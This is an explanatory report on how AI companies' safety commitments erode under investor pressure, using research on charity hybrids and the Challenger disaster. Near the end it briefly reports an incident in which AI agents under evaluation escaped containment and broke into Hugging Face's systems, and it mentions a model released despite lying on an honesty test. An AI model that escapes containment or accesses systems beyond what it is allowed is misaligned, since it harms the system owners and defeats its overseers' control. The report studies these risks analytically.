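# Gradual and conflict-driven erosion of safety commitments at AI companies with commercial investors

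## What are AI companies' safety commitments, and when has one eroded?

A safety commitment is an AI developer's public promise to do or not do something for the sake of safety. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have both made many such promises and taken very large sums from investors who expect a return. Critics argue that taking this money weakens the promises. The companies usually reply that they changed a rule because they had learned something, or because the old one no longer made sense. Judging between these explanations requires knowing why the companies took the money, what investors got for it, what kinds of promises there are, and what counts as weakening a promise.

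### Capital and legal form

OpenAI began in 2015 as a charity. According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations and at least $100 million more in computing credits and discounts from cloud companies. Its founders had thought that progress would come mainly from the ideas of top researchers, but they came to think that it depended on compute, the chips and data centres used to train and run models. In 2019 OpenAI estimated that it would have to raise about $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as a system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That was some seventy times what donors had given in cash. OpenAI later wrote that making its services broadly available required hundreds of billions of dollars and might eventually require trillions.

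Anthropic, founded in 2021, was never a charity, and its spending commitments are on a similar scale. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public lists $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. One contract, with Amazon, commits it to at least $110 billion over ten years, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The share sale in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Little of this money covers past spending, and investors are instead backing Anthropic's promises to pay for computers it has yet to use. Before the sale, Anthropic still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, according to *Anthropic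 Files Its S-1* by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026).

What investors get in return has changed over time. OpenAI (2019) capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in, with anything above that going to its charity, and planned lower caps for later rounds. Microsoft, which invested $1 billion that year, also became OpenAI's preferred partner for selling any technology short of AGI, as Fortune (2019) reported. By the end of 2024, OpenAI wrote that investors needed "conventional equity" at the scale of capital it now wanted. They have had it since October 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, its charitable foundation then held 26% of the company, Microsoft about 27%, and employees and other investors 47%, all in the same ordinary stock. Buyers of Anthropic's shares also get an ordinary claim on profits, but not much control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration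 Statement* (2026), a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the general vote, and an outside trust elects most of the directors.

Four legal forms recur in this history. A charity (in American usage, a nonprofit) has no owners and must put any surplus back into its stated purpose. A capped-profit company, which OpenAI devised in 2019, pays investors up to a fixed multiple of their stake and passes the rest to the charity that controls it. A public benefit corporation, or PBC, is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of the people the company affects, and a stated public benefit. A company with a mission trust lets a body with no financial stake choose some or most of its directors. Anthropic is a PBC with such a trust. OpenAI is now a PBC controlled by its foundation.

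The PBC duty is weaker than it sounds. In Delaware, where most large American companies register, directors of a conventional company may consider other people's interests only so far as this helps stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change-of-Control Transaction* (2026). PBC directors must balance those interests with stockholders' interests. But under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, they owe no duty to the public whom the benefit concerns, and only stockholders with at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce the balancing. In a listed company, $2 million worth of shares is enough if that is less than 2%. The first court ruling on these duties came on 29 July 2026. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations* (Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues, 2026)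 concludes from it that a board has wide protection if it acts on good information, without a conflict of interest and with a rational purpose.

So the form allows a board to put safety first but seldom requires it to. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives a similar reason for adding a trust: PBC status legally permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them answerable to anyone except stockholders.

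### Where a promise stands and who can change it

A safety commitment can be close to law or close to advertising, depending on which document contains it. It is usually most binding in the corporate charter, the certificate of incorporation that a company files with the state. Changing the charter generally requires board approval and a stockholder vote. Even this protection has weakened, since Delaware in 2020 abolished the supermajority vote that a company previously needed to give up its status as a public benefit corporation (PBC), as Cooley notes.

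OpenAI also has a document titled "Charter", but it is a published statement of principles and has no legal force by itself. OpenAI gave it force by contract in 2019, when every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's obligation to the Charter came first, even at the expense of their own stake. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against OpenAI's later restructuring, says the duty comes from the for-profit company's operating agreement. Such a contract lasts only as long as its parties want it to, and the public was not a party. OpenAI also wrote in its 2019 announcement that it might update the arrangement "as the world changes".

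Another kind of commitment is the frontier safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The company writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can rewrite it. Brittney Gallagher, who writes for a watchdog group called the Midas Project, describes two outside constraints in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the large American developers promised governments that they would keep to their frameworks, and laws in California and New York require developers to publish a framework and follow it. Neither law settles what the framework has to contain. Gallagher reports that Anthropic met the California law with a separate, thinner document, which left its detailed policy voluntary.

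A budget promise commits money, staff or computing power. In its share filing, for example, Anthropic promises $200 million for work with governments on AI's economic effects. Management can let a promise like this lapse by spending slowly, without changing its wording.

Public statements are the easiest commitments to change. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company would pace its training and release of AI systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, as Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. He could say something different next year without anyone's consent. It is also unclear how much he promised. Three weeks earlier, Mowshowitz had read the share filing to mean that Anthropic would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.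 Whether the two are consistent depends on what "pace" means, which Amodei's message did not define.

### Mission drift and the four measures of erosion

OpenAI and Anthropic are both hybrid organisations, which combine the purposes and methods of different sectors. Both combine a charity's mission with a company's need for profit. Management scholars took the term "mission drift" from research on smaller hybrids, such as lenders to the poor that began to seek better-off customers. Frontier AI developers are strongly exposed to two pressures that Cornforth (2014), in *Understanding and combating mission drift in social enterprises*, identifies as causes of mission drift: heavy dependence on one provider of resources, and the demands of competing institutional environments.

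Grimes, Williams and Zhao's *Anchors Aweigh* (2019) defines mission drift as the gap that outsiders perceive between what an organisation does and their image of it. The definition builds on the idea of inconsistent action, meaning action that departs from the organisation's earlier pattern. Outsiders judge both whether the organisation is being true to itself (authenticity) and whether it is keeping up with its surroundings (responsiveness). These judgements vary independently, so the same change can look like both a betrayal and a sensible adaptation.

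An organisation can therefore reduce drift, in this sense, without changing what it does. It can justify the new action as part of the old mission. It can state the mission broadly enough to cover both old and new, which Grimes and colleagues call "abstracting". Or it can set up a visible structure that makes it look attentive and keep its core activities separate from that structure, which they call "decoupling". They also argue that changes will seem less inauthentic when leaders coordinate and announce them than when they are scattered and unplanned. If they are right, a well-managed retreat from a safety promise will cause less public anger than a clumsy one, so public anger is a poor measure of how much the promise has weakened.

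The older and plainer sense suits the question better: mission drift is a shift of an organisation's actions away from the purpose it was founded for. Erosion is narrower, because it happens to a particular promise. It is a loss on one or more of four measures, without an equivalent replacement:

- what the commitment requires the company to do
- how firmly it binds, which depends on the verb ("will" or "aims to") and on who can change or enforce the text
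- what it covers: which models, which activities, which dangers
- whether the company carries it out

An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose a developer's safety framework contains the sentence "We will pause if safeguards are inadequate", and the company later rewrites it three times. The original wording scores 2 on every measure, a partial loss scores 1, and a score of 0 means little or nothing remains. Suppose also that the company's testers find safeguards inadequate once under each wording. The company pauses everything under the original wording and holds back the release under the second. Under the third, it releases its model because a competitor is already selling a similar one. Under the fourth, it releases the model, and there is no record of a discussion.

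| Wording in force | Requires | Binds | Covers | Carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will pause if safeguards are inadequate." | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| "We will pause the release of a model if its safeguards are inadequate." | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "We will pause the release of a model if its safeguards are inadequate, unless a competitor has released a similar one." | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| "We intend to consider pausing a release where safeguards appear inadequate, in light of competitors' actions." | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

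The first rewrite looks like a clarification, but it lets the company keep training the model and using it internally. After the second, the company has released a model with inadequate safeguards without breaking its promise, so an auditor who checked only compliance would find nothing wrong. The last version requires only a single meeting, which the company does not hold. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a promise that requires nothing has no value, however binding it is.

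The original sentence also does not settle who decides what is "inadequate", so a company can lower its private standard without changing a word. This is a loss on the fourth measure, and the hardest one for outsiders to see. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, has said that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked the dangerous capabilities, though he does not believe the company made unreasonable calls as a result. A company can also weaken a commitment openly, by reading its text more narrowly. Gallagher describes how xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a particular honesty test. A week later it released a model that scored 71.9%, on the grounds that the rule did not apply to a model for writing code.

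### Erosion or justified revision

A developer is sometimes right to drop a safety rule. It may have tied a safeguard to a test that turns out to measure the wrong thing, or found a control that does the same job better. Anyone who defends a change as a justified revision has to show that one of these is true.

To show that the rule was mistaken, the company has to name the assumption that failed and give evidence of the failure beyond the fact that compliance is burdensome. A flaw that researchers wrote up a year before anyone wanted to ship the model is better evidence than one found in launch week. To show that something better replaced the rule, the company has to point to a substitute that is already written, guards against the same danger, and does at least as well on the four measures.

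A critic who claims that a safety commitment has eroded has to identify the measure by which it weakened, and show that the danger is still there and that nothing equivalent replaced the commitment. The critic does not have to prove bad faith, because people with excellent motives can also erode a commitment.

An appeal to competition could fit either reading. Gallagher reports that Anthropic decided in February 2026 to drop its pledge to pause because, according to its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, it could not bind itself alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". If this means that pausing alone would never have reduced the danger, then the company is saying the pledge was a mistake, and it would have to explain what it has learned about its rivals since making it. If it means that a pause would have helped but required too great a sacrifice, then the commitment eroded, even though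 the company had a reason.

OpenAI's mission statement is a good first test case. The 2015 version included the aim of benefiting humanity "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". OpenAI dropped those words in 2019 and maintains that the new wording served the same goal. The argument that the original commitment was a mistake is fairly strong, because the founders had assumed that a charity could pay for the work, and the figures show that it could not. The argument that OpenAI replaced the commitment with something equivalent is weaker. In 2019 it offered two substitutes for independence from investors: a cap on their profits, which lasted until October 2025, and their signed agreement that the Charter came first.

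## Where does the distinction between gradual and conflict-driven drift come from?

Charities faced this problem before AI companies did. *The governance of hybrid organisations* (Cornforth and Spear, 2010) reports that earned income rose from 33% of British voluntary organisations' income in 1994/5 to 47% in 2003/4, when about a quarter of their total income came from public contracts. Researchers asked whether this money was undermining the charities' missions. Some of the organisations they studied had become more businesslike with little dispute, while in others the board and managers came into conflict.

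The distinction between gradual and conflict-driven drift is a way of sorting such cases. It draws mainly on two theories of mixed organisations in general, one by David Billis and one by Chris Skelcher and Steven Rathgeb Smith. Neither theory is specifically about weakened promises. Drift and conflict are also separate in this research, and an organisation can have either without the other. Karré (2021) lists the drawbacks of mixing sectors, placing mission drift under the opportunism that ambiguous purposes encourage and listing clashes between people from different backgrounds as a separate item.

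### Billis on sectors and depth

David Billis's *Towards a theory of hybrid organizations* (2010) starts from three sectors: private, public and "third", which consists of charities, associations and other bodies that belong to neither business nor the state. Each sector has its own principles, which Seibel (2015) summarises in *Welfare Mixes and Hybridity* as covering ownership, governance and operational priorities. A company belongs to shareholders, who vote in proportion to their shares, and is funded by sales. A public body answers to citizens through elections and is funded by taxes. Billis's typical third-sector organisation is an association. Its members elect the board, they and other volunteers do the work, and their fees and donations fund it.

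A hybrid works on the principles of more than one sector but has its roots in one. Billis (2013) later called this a "prime accountability" theory in *The Symbiotic Relationship between Social Enterprise and Hybridity*, meaning that a hybrid ultimately answers to the owners and principles of a single sector.

One of the two distinctions Billis draws among hybrids concerns their origin. An organic hybrid becomes mixed over time, while an enacted hybrid is mixed from the start. OpenAI is organic because it began as a charity and later added a company. Anthropic is closer to an enacted hybrid.

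The other distinction concerns depth. Shallow hybridity is limited borrowing from another sector, as when an association hires one or two staff but its members still run it. Entrenched hybridity is borrowing that has reached governance and operations. Cornforth and Spear, whose chapter appears in the same book as Billis's, apply his term "entrenched hybridity" to voluntary agencies with a larger paid staff under a hierarchy of professional managers.

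Cornforth and Spear use "entrenched" to describe only how deep an organization's hybridity goes. An agency can be entrenched without any dispute, so their older distinction between shallow and entrenched hybridity does not correspond to the one between gradual and conflict-driven drift.

Conflict appears in the cases, mostly while an organisation is changing. Cornforth and Spear cite earlier case studies by Cornforth and Edwards, which found that hiring a hierarchy of paid staff can cause conflict between the board and managers while they work out their roles. Large funders cause a different kind of conflict. Some English councils transferred their sports centres to independent trusts and continued to give them grants. One interviewee reported that councils now wanted a share of the surplus or threatened to reduce the next year's grant. At a children's charity, people worried about the reserves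 kept proposing higher fees, and those focused on its charitable work kept resisting because the fees would hurt the families it served.

Paid staff can help keep an organisation to its mission, but employing them can also add to the pressure to change. Billis suggests that the commitment of staff and volunteers may make up for the lack of an active membership, because they demand that the board account for itself and keep to the mission. Cornforth and Spear doubt that having paid staff is a sign of entrenched hybridity, since charities often hire people simply to do more work or to get expertise. But they accept that a payroll adds to the pressure to find contracts or trading income, which can lead to further hybridisation. A charity can change a good deal this way without anyone having proposed it.

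### Two kinds or many degrees?

Buckingham (2010), in *Hybridity, diversity and the division of labour in the third sector*, objects that hybridity has stages or degrees, where Billis has two kinds. She interviewed people at 20 organisations that helped single homeless people in Hampshire and Southampton in 2007 and 2008, when government contracts were becoming more competitive and officials were monitoring them more closely. She sorted the organisations into four groups by their characteristics and their response to contracting:

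- Five "comfortable contractors", typically housing associations, were businesslike and had no volunteers or donated income.
- Seven "compliant contractors" were charities that had become businesslike, depended heavily on contracts and had few or no volunteers and little or no donated income.
- Four "cautious contractors" took government contracts but also had significant donations and used volunteers. They had tensions between their various stakeholders, and they resisted the government's requirements or struggled to adapt to them.
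- Four "community-based non-contractors" ran almost entirely on volunteers and took no government contracts.

The compliant and cautious contractors are the closest this research comes to showing the two patterns side by side. Both groups worked under government contracts, but the arguments occurred in the charities that had kept their own donors and volunteers. Independent money may well keep an argument going, but the study cannot establish this because Buckingham used income and volunteering to define the groups, the numbers are small, and a single round of interviews shows little about how quickly each charity had changed.

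The objection about degrees is sound, and later work seems to have moved in the same direction. *A Framework for Exploring the Degree of Hybridity in Social Entrepreneurship* describes a shift from asking whether an organisation is a hybrid to placing it on a continuum between a strong social logic and a strong economic one. Erosion needs a similar scale, because a safety framework that loses one clause a year may never cross a visible line from shallow to entrenched, yet may require very little after five years. Billis's pair is still useful for asking whether a change has reached the way an organisation governs itself, since a new kind of board is usually harder to give up than a new source of income.

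### Five ways to combine competing logics

In *Theorizing Hybridity*, Skelcher and Smith (2014) describe how people in an organisation reason in terms of institutional logics. An institutional logic is a set of assumptions, values and practices that people use to judge what counts as a good decision. Under a market logic, a good decision is profitable. Under a community logic, it is loyal to the people the organisation belongs to, and under a professional logic, it is one that qualified colleagues would respect. People also draw their identities at work from these logics, so a new one can threaten their sense of what their job is, as well as the budget.

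In this theory, a hybrid is an organisation in which several logics operate. Skelcher and Smith describe five forms it can take.

A segmented hybrid puts the logics in separate units of one organisation. Skelcher and Smith's example is a charity that is funded by donations and runs a small clothes-recycling business to pay for one-off projects. A segregated hybrid puts the logics in separate but connected organisations, such as a membership charity with open board meetings and an affiliated foundation whose board of wealthy donors meets in private. The first form tends to turn into the second as fundraising grows and becomes more commercial. Skelcher and Smith call this process "organic hybridization", a phrase they borrow from Billis.

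In an assimilated hybrid, the original logic remains dominant, but the organisation adopts some of the language and practices of a new one. Skelcher and Smith describe a charity that now talks to its funders about performance targets but still manages its staff in the old paternalistic way. In a blended hybrid, the logics merge into something new. For example, a community organisation in Hartford, Connecticut, runs a restaurant that trains and employs disadvantaged young people, and its income comes from restaurant sales, government contracts and foundation grants.

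A blocked hybrid stalls because it cannot reconcile its logics. One example is an American community health agency whose volunteer founders stayed on as its board after it became a formal nonprofit. The new executive director wanted growth and was more entrepreneurial. The two sides saw the agency so differently that it had great difficulty pursuing its own priorities.

Assimilated and blended hybrids fit gradual drift because a new logic can become established in them without an ongoing dispute. *Managing Hybridity in a Changing Welfare Mix*, a Belgian case study, describes a blended hybrid whose staff found their own ways of handling competing demands in their daily work. Over time, management and service delivery took priority, and the mission of participation and emancipation suffered.

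Neither type implies drift, however. Assimilation can be a way of resisting it. When the government of Alberta tried to bring a businesslike logic into health care, doctors learned to appear compliant while keeping their clinical autonomy. A charity whose reports fill up with targets may be doing the same, and it has drifted only if its practice has changed to match. The usual worry about an AI developer is the opposite, that it will adopt the language of safety while its practice stays commercial. In both cases the published text is weak evidence of what the organisation does, so someone has to check its practice.

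The blocked hybrid fits unresolved conflict, which is not yet drift. The health agency was stuck but had not moved away from its purpose. Conflict-driven drift occurs only if the funders or managers win, and Skelcher and Smith have no separate type for an organisation in which one side has won. They predict that blockage is likely when the logics give people very different identities, though strong shared values may make it less likely. They also predict that turbulent surroundings favour blending, because turbulence leaves room for invention.

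### Lyon and Sheffield

McMullin and Skelcher (2018), in *The Impact of Societal-Level Institutional Logics on Hybridity*, applied the typology to ten community organisations, five in Lyon and five in Sheffield, with between 14 and 90 staff each. They carried out 20 interviews, including interviews with all ten directors. They also read plans and annual reports and attended some of the meetings. They then coded the material for state, market and community logics in each organisation's rules, its everyday practices and the stories its people told about it.

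McMullin and Skelcher classified all five Lyon organisations as blended and found virtually no market logic in them. The organisations were neighbourhood centres that had signed a national charter committing them to dignity, solidarity and democracy, and they had combined the aims of the French state with those of the neighbourhood.

The study classified the Sheffield organisations as assimilated. They dated from the late 1990s, when European and British regeneration money was plentiful but came with strict conditions. One director gave the example of a street where houses 1 to 20 qualified for help and number 21 did not. After several years the money ended. The same director said about half the groups in the city "just closed down overnight", leaving perhaps eight or ten strong ones. The five in the study had survived by adopting business plans, contracts and targets while trying to keep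 their roots in the neighbourhood. Another director said the organisation had to make a surplus to deliver services according to its values.

The result counts against the prediction about turbulence. Blending appeared in Lyon, where relations between charities and the state had hardly changed for decades, and not in Sheffield, where funding had collapsed. McMullin and Skelcher attribute the difference to national traditions of government. That reading is reasonable but hardly firm, because the study covers only two cities and ten organisations.

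The Sheffield groups that failed may matter more here than those that survived. McMullin and Skelcher class many of them as blocked hybrids, which could not reconcile a market logic with the state and community logics they had started with. Those groups were not among the five case studies, so the classification rests largely on what survivors remembered. If organisations that fall into conflict or deadlock tend to disappear, studies of surviving organisations will make quiet adaptation look more common than it was. The choice of interviewees could bias the findings in the same direction, since in four of the five Lyon centres only the director gave an interview, and directors may be reluctant to report a rebellion against themselves.

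The study also does not measure mission drift. It shows how logics combined, but an organisation whose logics were blended or assimilated may have kept its purpose.

### From charities to AI companies

This research concerns health agencies, homeless shelters and neighbourhood centres. Its account of how competing logics affect people probably applies to OpenAI and Anthropic, since their engineers and executives also have professional identities. Its findings about how often each outcome occurs do not apply, because the money and incentives are so different.

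At AI companies, investors and computing suppliers take the place of the charities' donors and government funders. The Sheffield funders wanted particular services on particular streets, and they could stop paying. An investor wants the company to become more valuable, so it has an interest in any decision that affects the company's value, including a decision to delay a model. The investor usually cannot take its money back, but the company may need to raise more. Computing suppliers have no real counterpart in the charity studies. Anthropic has to pay what it owes under its contract with Amazon whether or not anyone at Amazon mentions safety. It is harder to argue with a bill than with a person, so this kind of pressure may well produce less open conflict.

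Managers and staff also have more to gain from growth. A charity's director may get a better salary or higher standing from it, but OpenAI's employees own shares. Billis counted on committed staff to hold a board to its mission. When staff own shares, an objection that delays a product may cost the objector money. Employees can still object, and a rich one can afford to resign, but the check Billis had in mind is less reliable than in a charity.

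Separating the logics is also harder. Cornforth and Spear explain that English charities must put any substantial trading that does not directly further their purposes into a subsidiary. This works quite well for a charity shop, because pricing second-hand clothes has little to do with the mission. The structure OpenAI adopted in 2019 resembles this form, with a charity in control of a profit-making company, but the company builds the systems that the charity's mission is about. Whether to release a model is therefore both a commercial and a safety decision, and it cannot be split between separate boards.

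A stalemate is probably shorter in an AI company, too. Skelcher and Smith cite research on nonprofits that performed badly for years but carried on because their funders were unable or unwilling to make them change. A developer with hundreds of billions of dollars in leases cannot stay deadlocked for long, so one side will have to give way, and the side that can raise the next funding round starts with an advantage.

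What counts as drift depends on how a company started. OpenAI began as a charity, so people can compare its conduct with the purpose it had before it took on investors. Anthropic has had commercial aims from the start, so critics have to compare its conduct with the specific promises it made.

### Speed and contest

The distinction between gradual and conflict-driven drift combines two questions: whether a commitment weakens gradually or suddenly, and whether anyone inside the company contests it. The two terms are therefore not opposites. Billis's question about depth is a third, and answering it doesn't answer either of the others.

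Drift can be slow or fast, and either can be contested or uncontested, which gives four combinations. The grid below is this report's own synthesis, and neither Billis nor Skelcher and Smith propose it. In its invented example, a developer promises outside testers eight weeks with every new model before release. Two years later the testers get one week, and nothing has replaced the other seven.

| | Nobody inside contests the change | People inside contest the change and lose |
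|---|---|---|
| **Slow** | The testers get seven weeks for a minor update, then six for the next model. Each release takes the previous one as its starting point. | Management makes the same small cuts. The head of testing objects in writing every time, and management overrules her every time. |
| **Fast** | Management cuts eight weeks to one in a single revision. Nobody objects, because the people who cared about the rule have left or think it no longer matters. | A competitor launches a model. The safety staff insist on the full eight weeks, the chief executive overrules them, and the testers get one week from then on. |

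An outsider who compares the first policy with the last sees the same loss in all four cases.

The slow, uncontested case is gradual drift. It includes what the sociologist Diane Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, in which people come to accept repeated departures from a safety norm as normal because no disaster follows. Both contested cases are conflict-driven drift if the dispute is sustained and funders or managers prevail. The dispute and the change can take different amounts of time. For example, people may argue for two years about a sentence that management then deletes in a day. Amoral drift, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales's term for companies' tendency to shed social commitments under market pressure, can happen quickly or slowly.

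A fast change that nobody contests is neither gradual nor conflict-driven, and it is easy to misread. A sudden reversal looks like the end of a fight, so a journalist may look for a conflict that never happened. Outsiders can also mistake slow change for consent, even when somebody has protested at every step. Silence inside a company is ambiguous too, because employees may agree with a change, not know about it, or think objecting is pointless.

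The combinations can also follow one another. Suppose the head of testing in the example loses her fourth argument and resigns, and her successor never expected more than four weeks. Nobody will resist the later cuts, and staff interviewed at that point will describe a company where nobody argues over testing. Similarly, some of Buckingham's compliant contractors may have argued before she arrived.

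## How can a commitment weaken when nobody inside is fighting over it?

Gradual drift can begin with an exception that almost anyone would grant. Suppose a developer has promised to test every new model for 30 days before release. One model is running late and a large customer is waiting. The testers have found nothing alarming by day 25, so the managers release it a few days early, and no harm follows. When someone schedules the next model some months later, the obvious choice is the shorter testing period that worked last time. The next small cut then starts from that period instead of from 30 days.

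The written rule changes last. After a few years the policy still promises 30 days of testing, although no recent test has lasted that long. An employee updating the document replaces "30 days" with "an appropriate period", and may well think this makes the policy more honest.

The company stops fully carrying out the commitment long before it changes the written requirements. Outsiders mostly see the document, so they notice the drift only when the text changes. By then, the company can truthfully reply that the new text describes what it already does.

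### How ten small cuts add up

Suppose the company shortens the test by 15% at each release. After *n* releases the test lasts 30 × 0.85ⁿ days.

| Release | Length of test (days) | Cut since the last release (days) | Total cut from 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5 | 4.5 | 15% |
| 2 | 21.7 | 3.8 | 28% |
| 5 | 13.3 | 2.3 | 56% |
| 8 | 8.2 | 1.4 | 73% |
| 10 | 5.9 | 1.0 | 80% |

After ten releases the test lasts about 5.9 days, a fifth of what the company promised. The first cut is the largest, at four and a half days, and each later cut is smaller. By the tenth release the managers want only one more day, and a tester who gave up four and a half days without complaint will find it awkward to object to losing one.

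Whether anyone notices depends on whether they compare each test with the previous one or with the original. A rule against cutting more than 20% from the previous test would allow every cut here, but a rule against going below 80% of the original 30 days would block the second cut.

The 15% is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. At 5% a release, the test would still last 18 days after ten releases. A shorter test is also not always worse. Testers with better tools might do in six days what used to take 30, although they would have to work five times as fast, and more capable models may need more testing. A company that has checked that the shorter test is good enough can defend the change as a justified revision. In gradual drift, nobody checks, because each cut looks too small to need a reason.

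### Challenger

Diane Vaughan developed the idea of normalisation of deviance by studying the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven astronauts. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between segments of the shuttle's booster rockets. According to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had expected hot gas to touch these rings. When gas burned them in tests and flights, both organisations raised the amount of damage they considered acceptable.

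The shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, eroded an O-ring in a booster joint by 0.053 inches. Nobody mentioned this at the top-level readiness review for the next flight. NASA's rules required a system like this to survive the failure of one part, and each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. In December 1982, managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which ran the booster programme, accepted that the backup might not work. NASA headquarters waived the requirement three months later, less than a week before a launch. Two officials told investigators that the waiver was meant to let that flight go ahead, but the official who signed it denied this.

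By 1984 the engineers had calculated that gas could erode a ring by at most 0.090 inches, and a laboratory test showed that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches gone. NASA accepted further erosion because of that margin of about 5%. On a flight in April 1985 one ring eroded by 0.171 inches and never sealed, and only the backup held. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, then placed a formal constraint on launches, but he waived it for every flight that followed, six in a row before Challenger. The senior officials who approved Challenger's launch didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

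The evening before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended against flying with the rings colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature at any earlier launch. The forecast for launch time was about 26. NASA's managers at Marshall challenged the recommendation, and Thiokol's management withdrew it after a private discussion. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, told the Presidential Commission that in earlier reviews his company had always had to show that the boosters were ready, but this time "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready."

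This reversal of the burden of proof probably decided the outcome. No shuttle had flown in such cold, so nobody could prove whether the seals would hold, and whichever side had to prove its case would lose. The data did contain a strong warning. All four flights with seals at 63 degrees or below had suffered heat damage, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66 degrees or above. The managers missed the pattern because they compared temperatures only among the flights with damage.

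In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan concluded that the launch was a mistake rather than misconduct, and that managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. She writes that engineers and managers "together developed a definition of the situation" that let them carry on despite repeated evidence of a problem (quoted in Times Higher Education's *Risk in the rules*).

The record supports her only in part. Roger Boisjoly, the Thiokol engineer who fought hardest against the launch, testified that he had a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly in normal conditions. That evening he was arguing about the cold, no longer about whether a shuttle should fly with seals that burned. But others had never accepted the existing seal design. As early as 1977, Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, called it unacceptable to leave the joint unchanged. Robert Ebeling of Thiokol had decided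 by December 1985 that the company should ship no more motors until it had fixed the seals. When the Commission asked if he had voiced this concern, he replied, "Unfortunately, not to the right people."

Challenger is therefore a mixed case. The accepted level of damage rose over several years with little effective resistance, and then managers won a short, open argument. The gradual rise made the argument easier to win, because by then even the strongest opponent was defending a much weaker standard than NASA's original one.

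### Four mechanisms at AI developers

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to the companies building the most advanced AI systems. It takes four mechanisms from research on organisational failure and illustrates them with Challenger, the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019.

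| Mechanism | What happens | Earlier example | What Barkett and colleagues point to in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Safety work comes to look like delay, and people who urge caution have to justify themselves. | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times. | A handful of laboratories compete with one another, and the United States competes with China. |
| False assurance from past success | People treat the absence of a disaster as evidence of safety. | Shuttles kept returning with burned O-rings. | Models pass standard tests, and their release causes no catastrophe. |
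| Structural secrecy | Division of labour and layers of reporting keep safety information from those who could act on it. | Reactor operators at Three Mile Island handled routine faults informally, without reporting them. | Safety, product and leadership teams work apart, and safety researchers have resigned in public. |
| Loss of independent oversight | Overseers come to trust and depend on the organisation they oversee. | Boeing's own employees did much of the safety certification for the American aviation regulator. | Developers write, apply and enforce their own safety policies. |

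The Boeing case is close to the shrinking test. Software called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. Boeing first designed it as a minor system for rare situations, then expanded its authority and made it rely on a single sensor. Each change was assessed as acceptable. In both crashes the sensor gave faulty readings, and the pilots could not override the software.

Barkett and colleagues also argue that normalisation works through following rules rather than breaking them, so a company can complete every safety process and still drift. The shuttle programme offers some support for this. Mulloy had the authority to waive the launch constraint, and he used it openly within his own part of NASA. One safety check even added to the danger. Engineers tested the seals by forcing air into the joints, and when they raised the pressure to make the test more reliable, the air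 blew more holes in the protective putty. One of the first nine flights had this kind of damage in the main joints, compared with more than half of the later ones.

The evidence that this is happening at AI companies is thinner. It consists mainly of the parallel with the three disasters, plus published policies, resignations and other researchers' work on competition and testing. Barkett and colleagues say they have no "smoking gun". They accept that resignations and repeated policy revisions, such as Anthropic's, could also come from organisations learning under difficult conditions.

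Barkett and colleagues chose the three disasters because investigators had documented them exceptionally well. That makes the cases useful for understanding how drift works, but, as they acknowledge, the cases cannot show how often drift ends in failure. If 100 organisations relaxed a safety rule in the same way and only three suffered a disaster, a study of those three would look the same as it would if all 100 had failed. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, health care and rail. This suggests that the pattern is widespread, but researchers applying the concept are likely to choose places where it seems to fit.

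Of the four mechanisms, weak oversight has the strongest support in AI, because anyone can read the policies and see who enforces them. Weak oversight makes drift easier, but it doesn't show that any has occurred. The resignations are questionable evidence of drift without conflict. A researcher who leaves and publicly accuses the company of putting products first has been in a dispute, which may point to conflict-driven drift instead. As evidence of false assurance, Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's account of an incident in July 2026, in which AI agents under evaluation escaped containment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that the danger is real, but normalisation depends on the absence of visible harm, and an event like this gives people a reason to re-examine the risks.

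Barkett and colleagues suggest a way to distinguish learning from normalisation. A company's policy revisions should follow new safety information if it is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalising. The idea is sensible but hard to apply when a rival's launch and a new safety finding arrive in the same month, which can easily happen in this industry.

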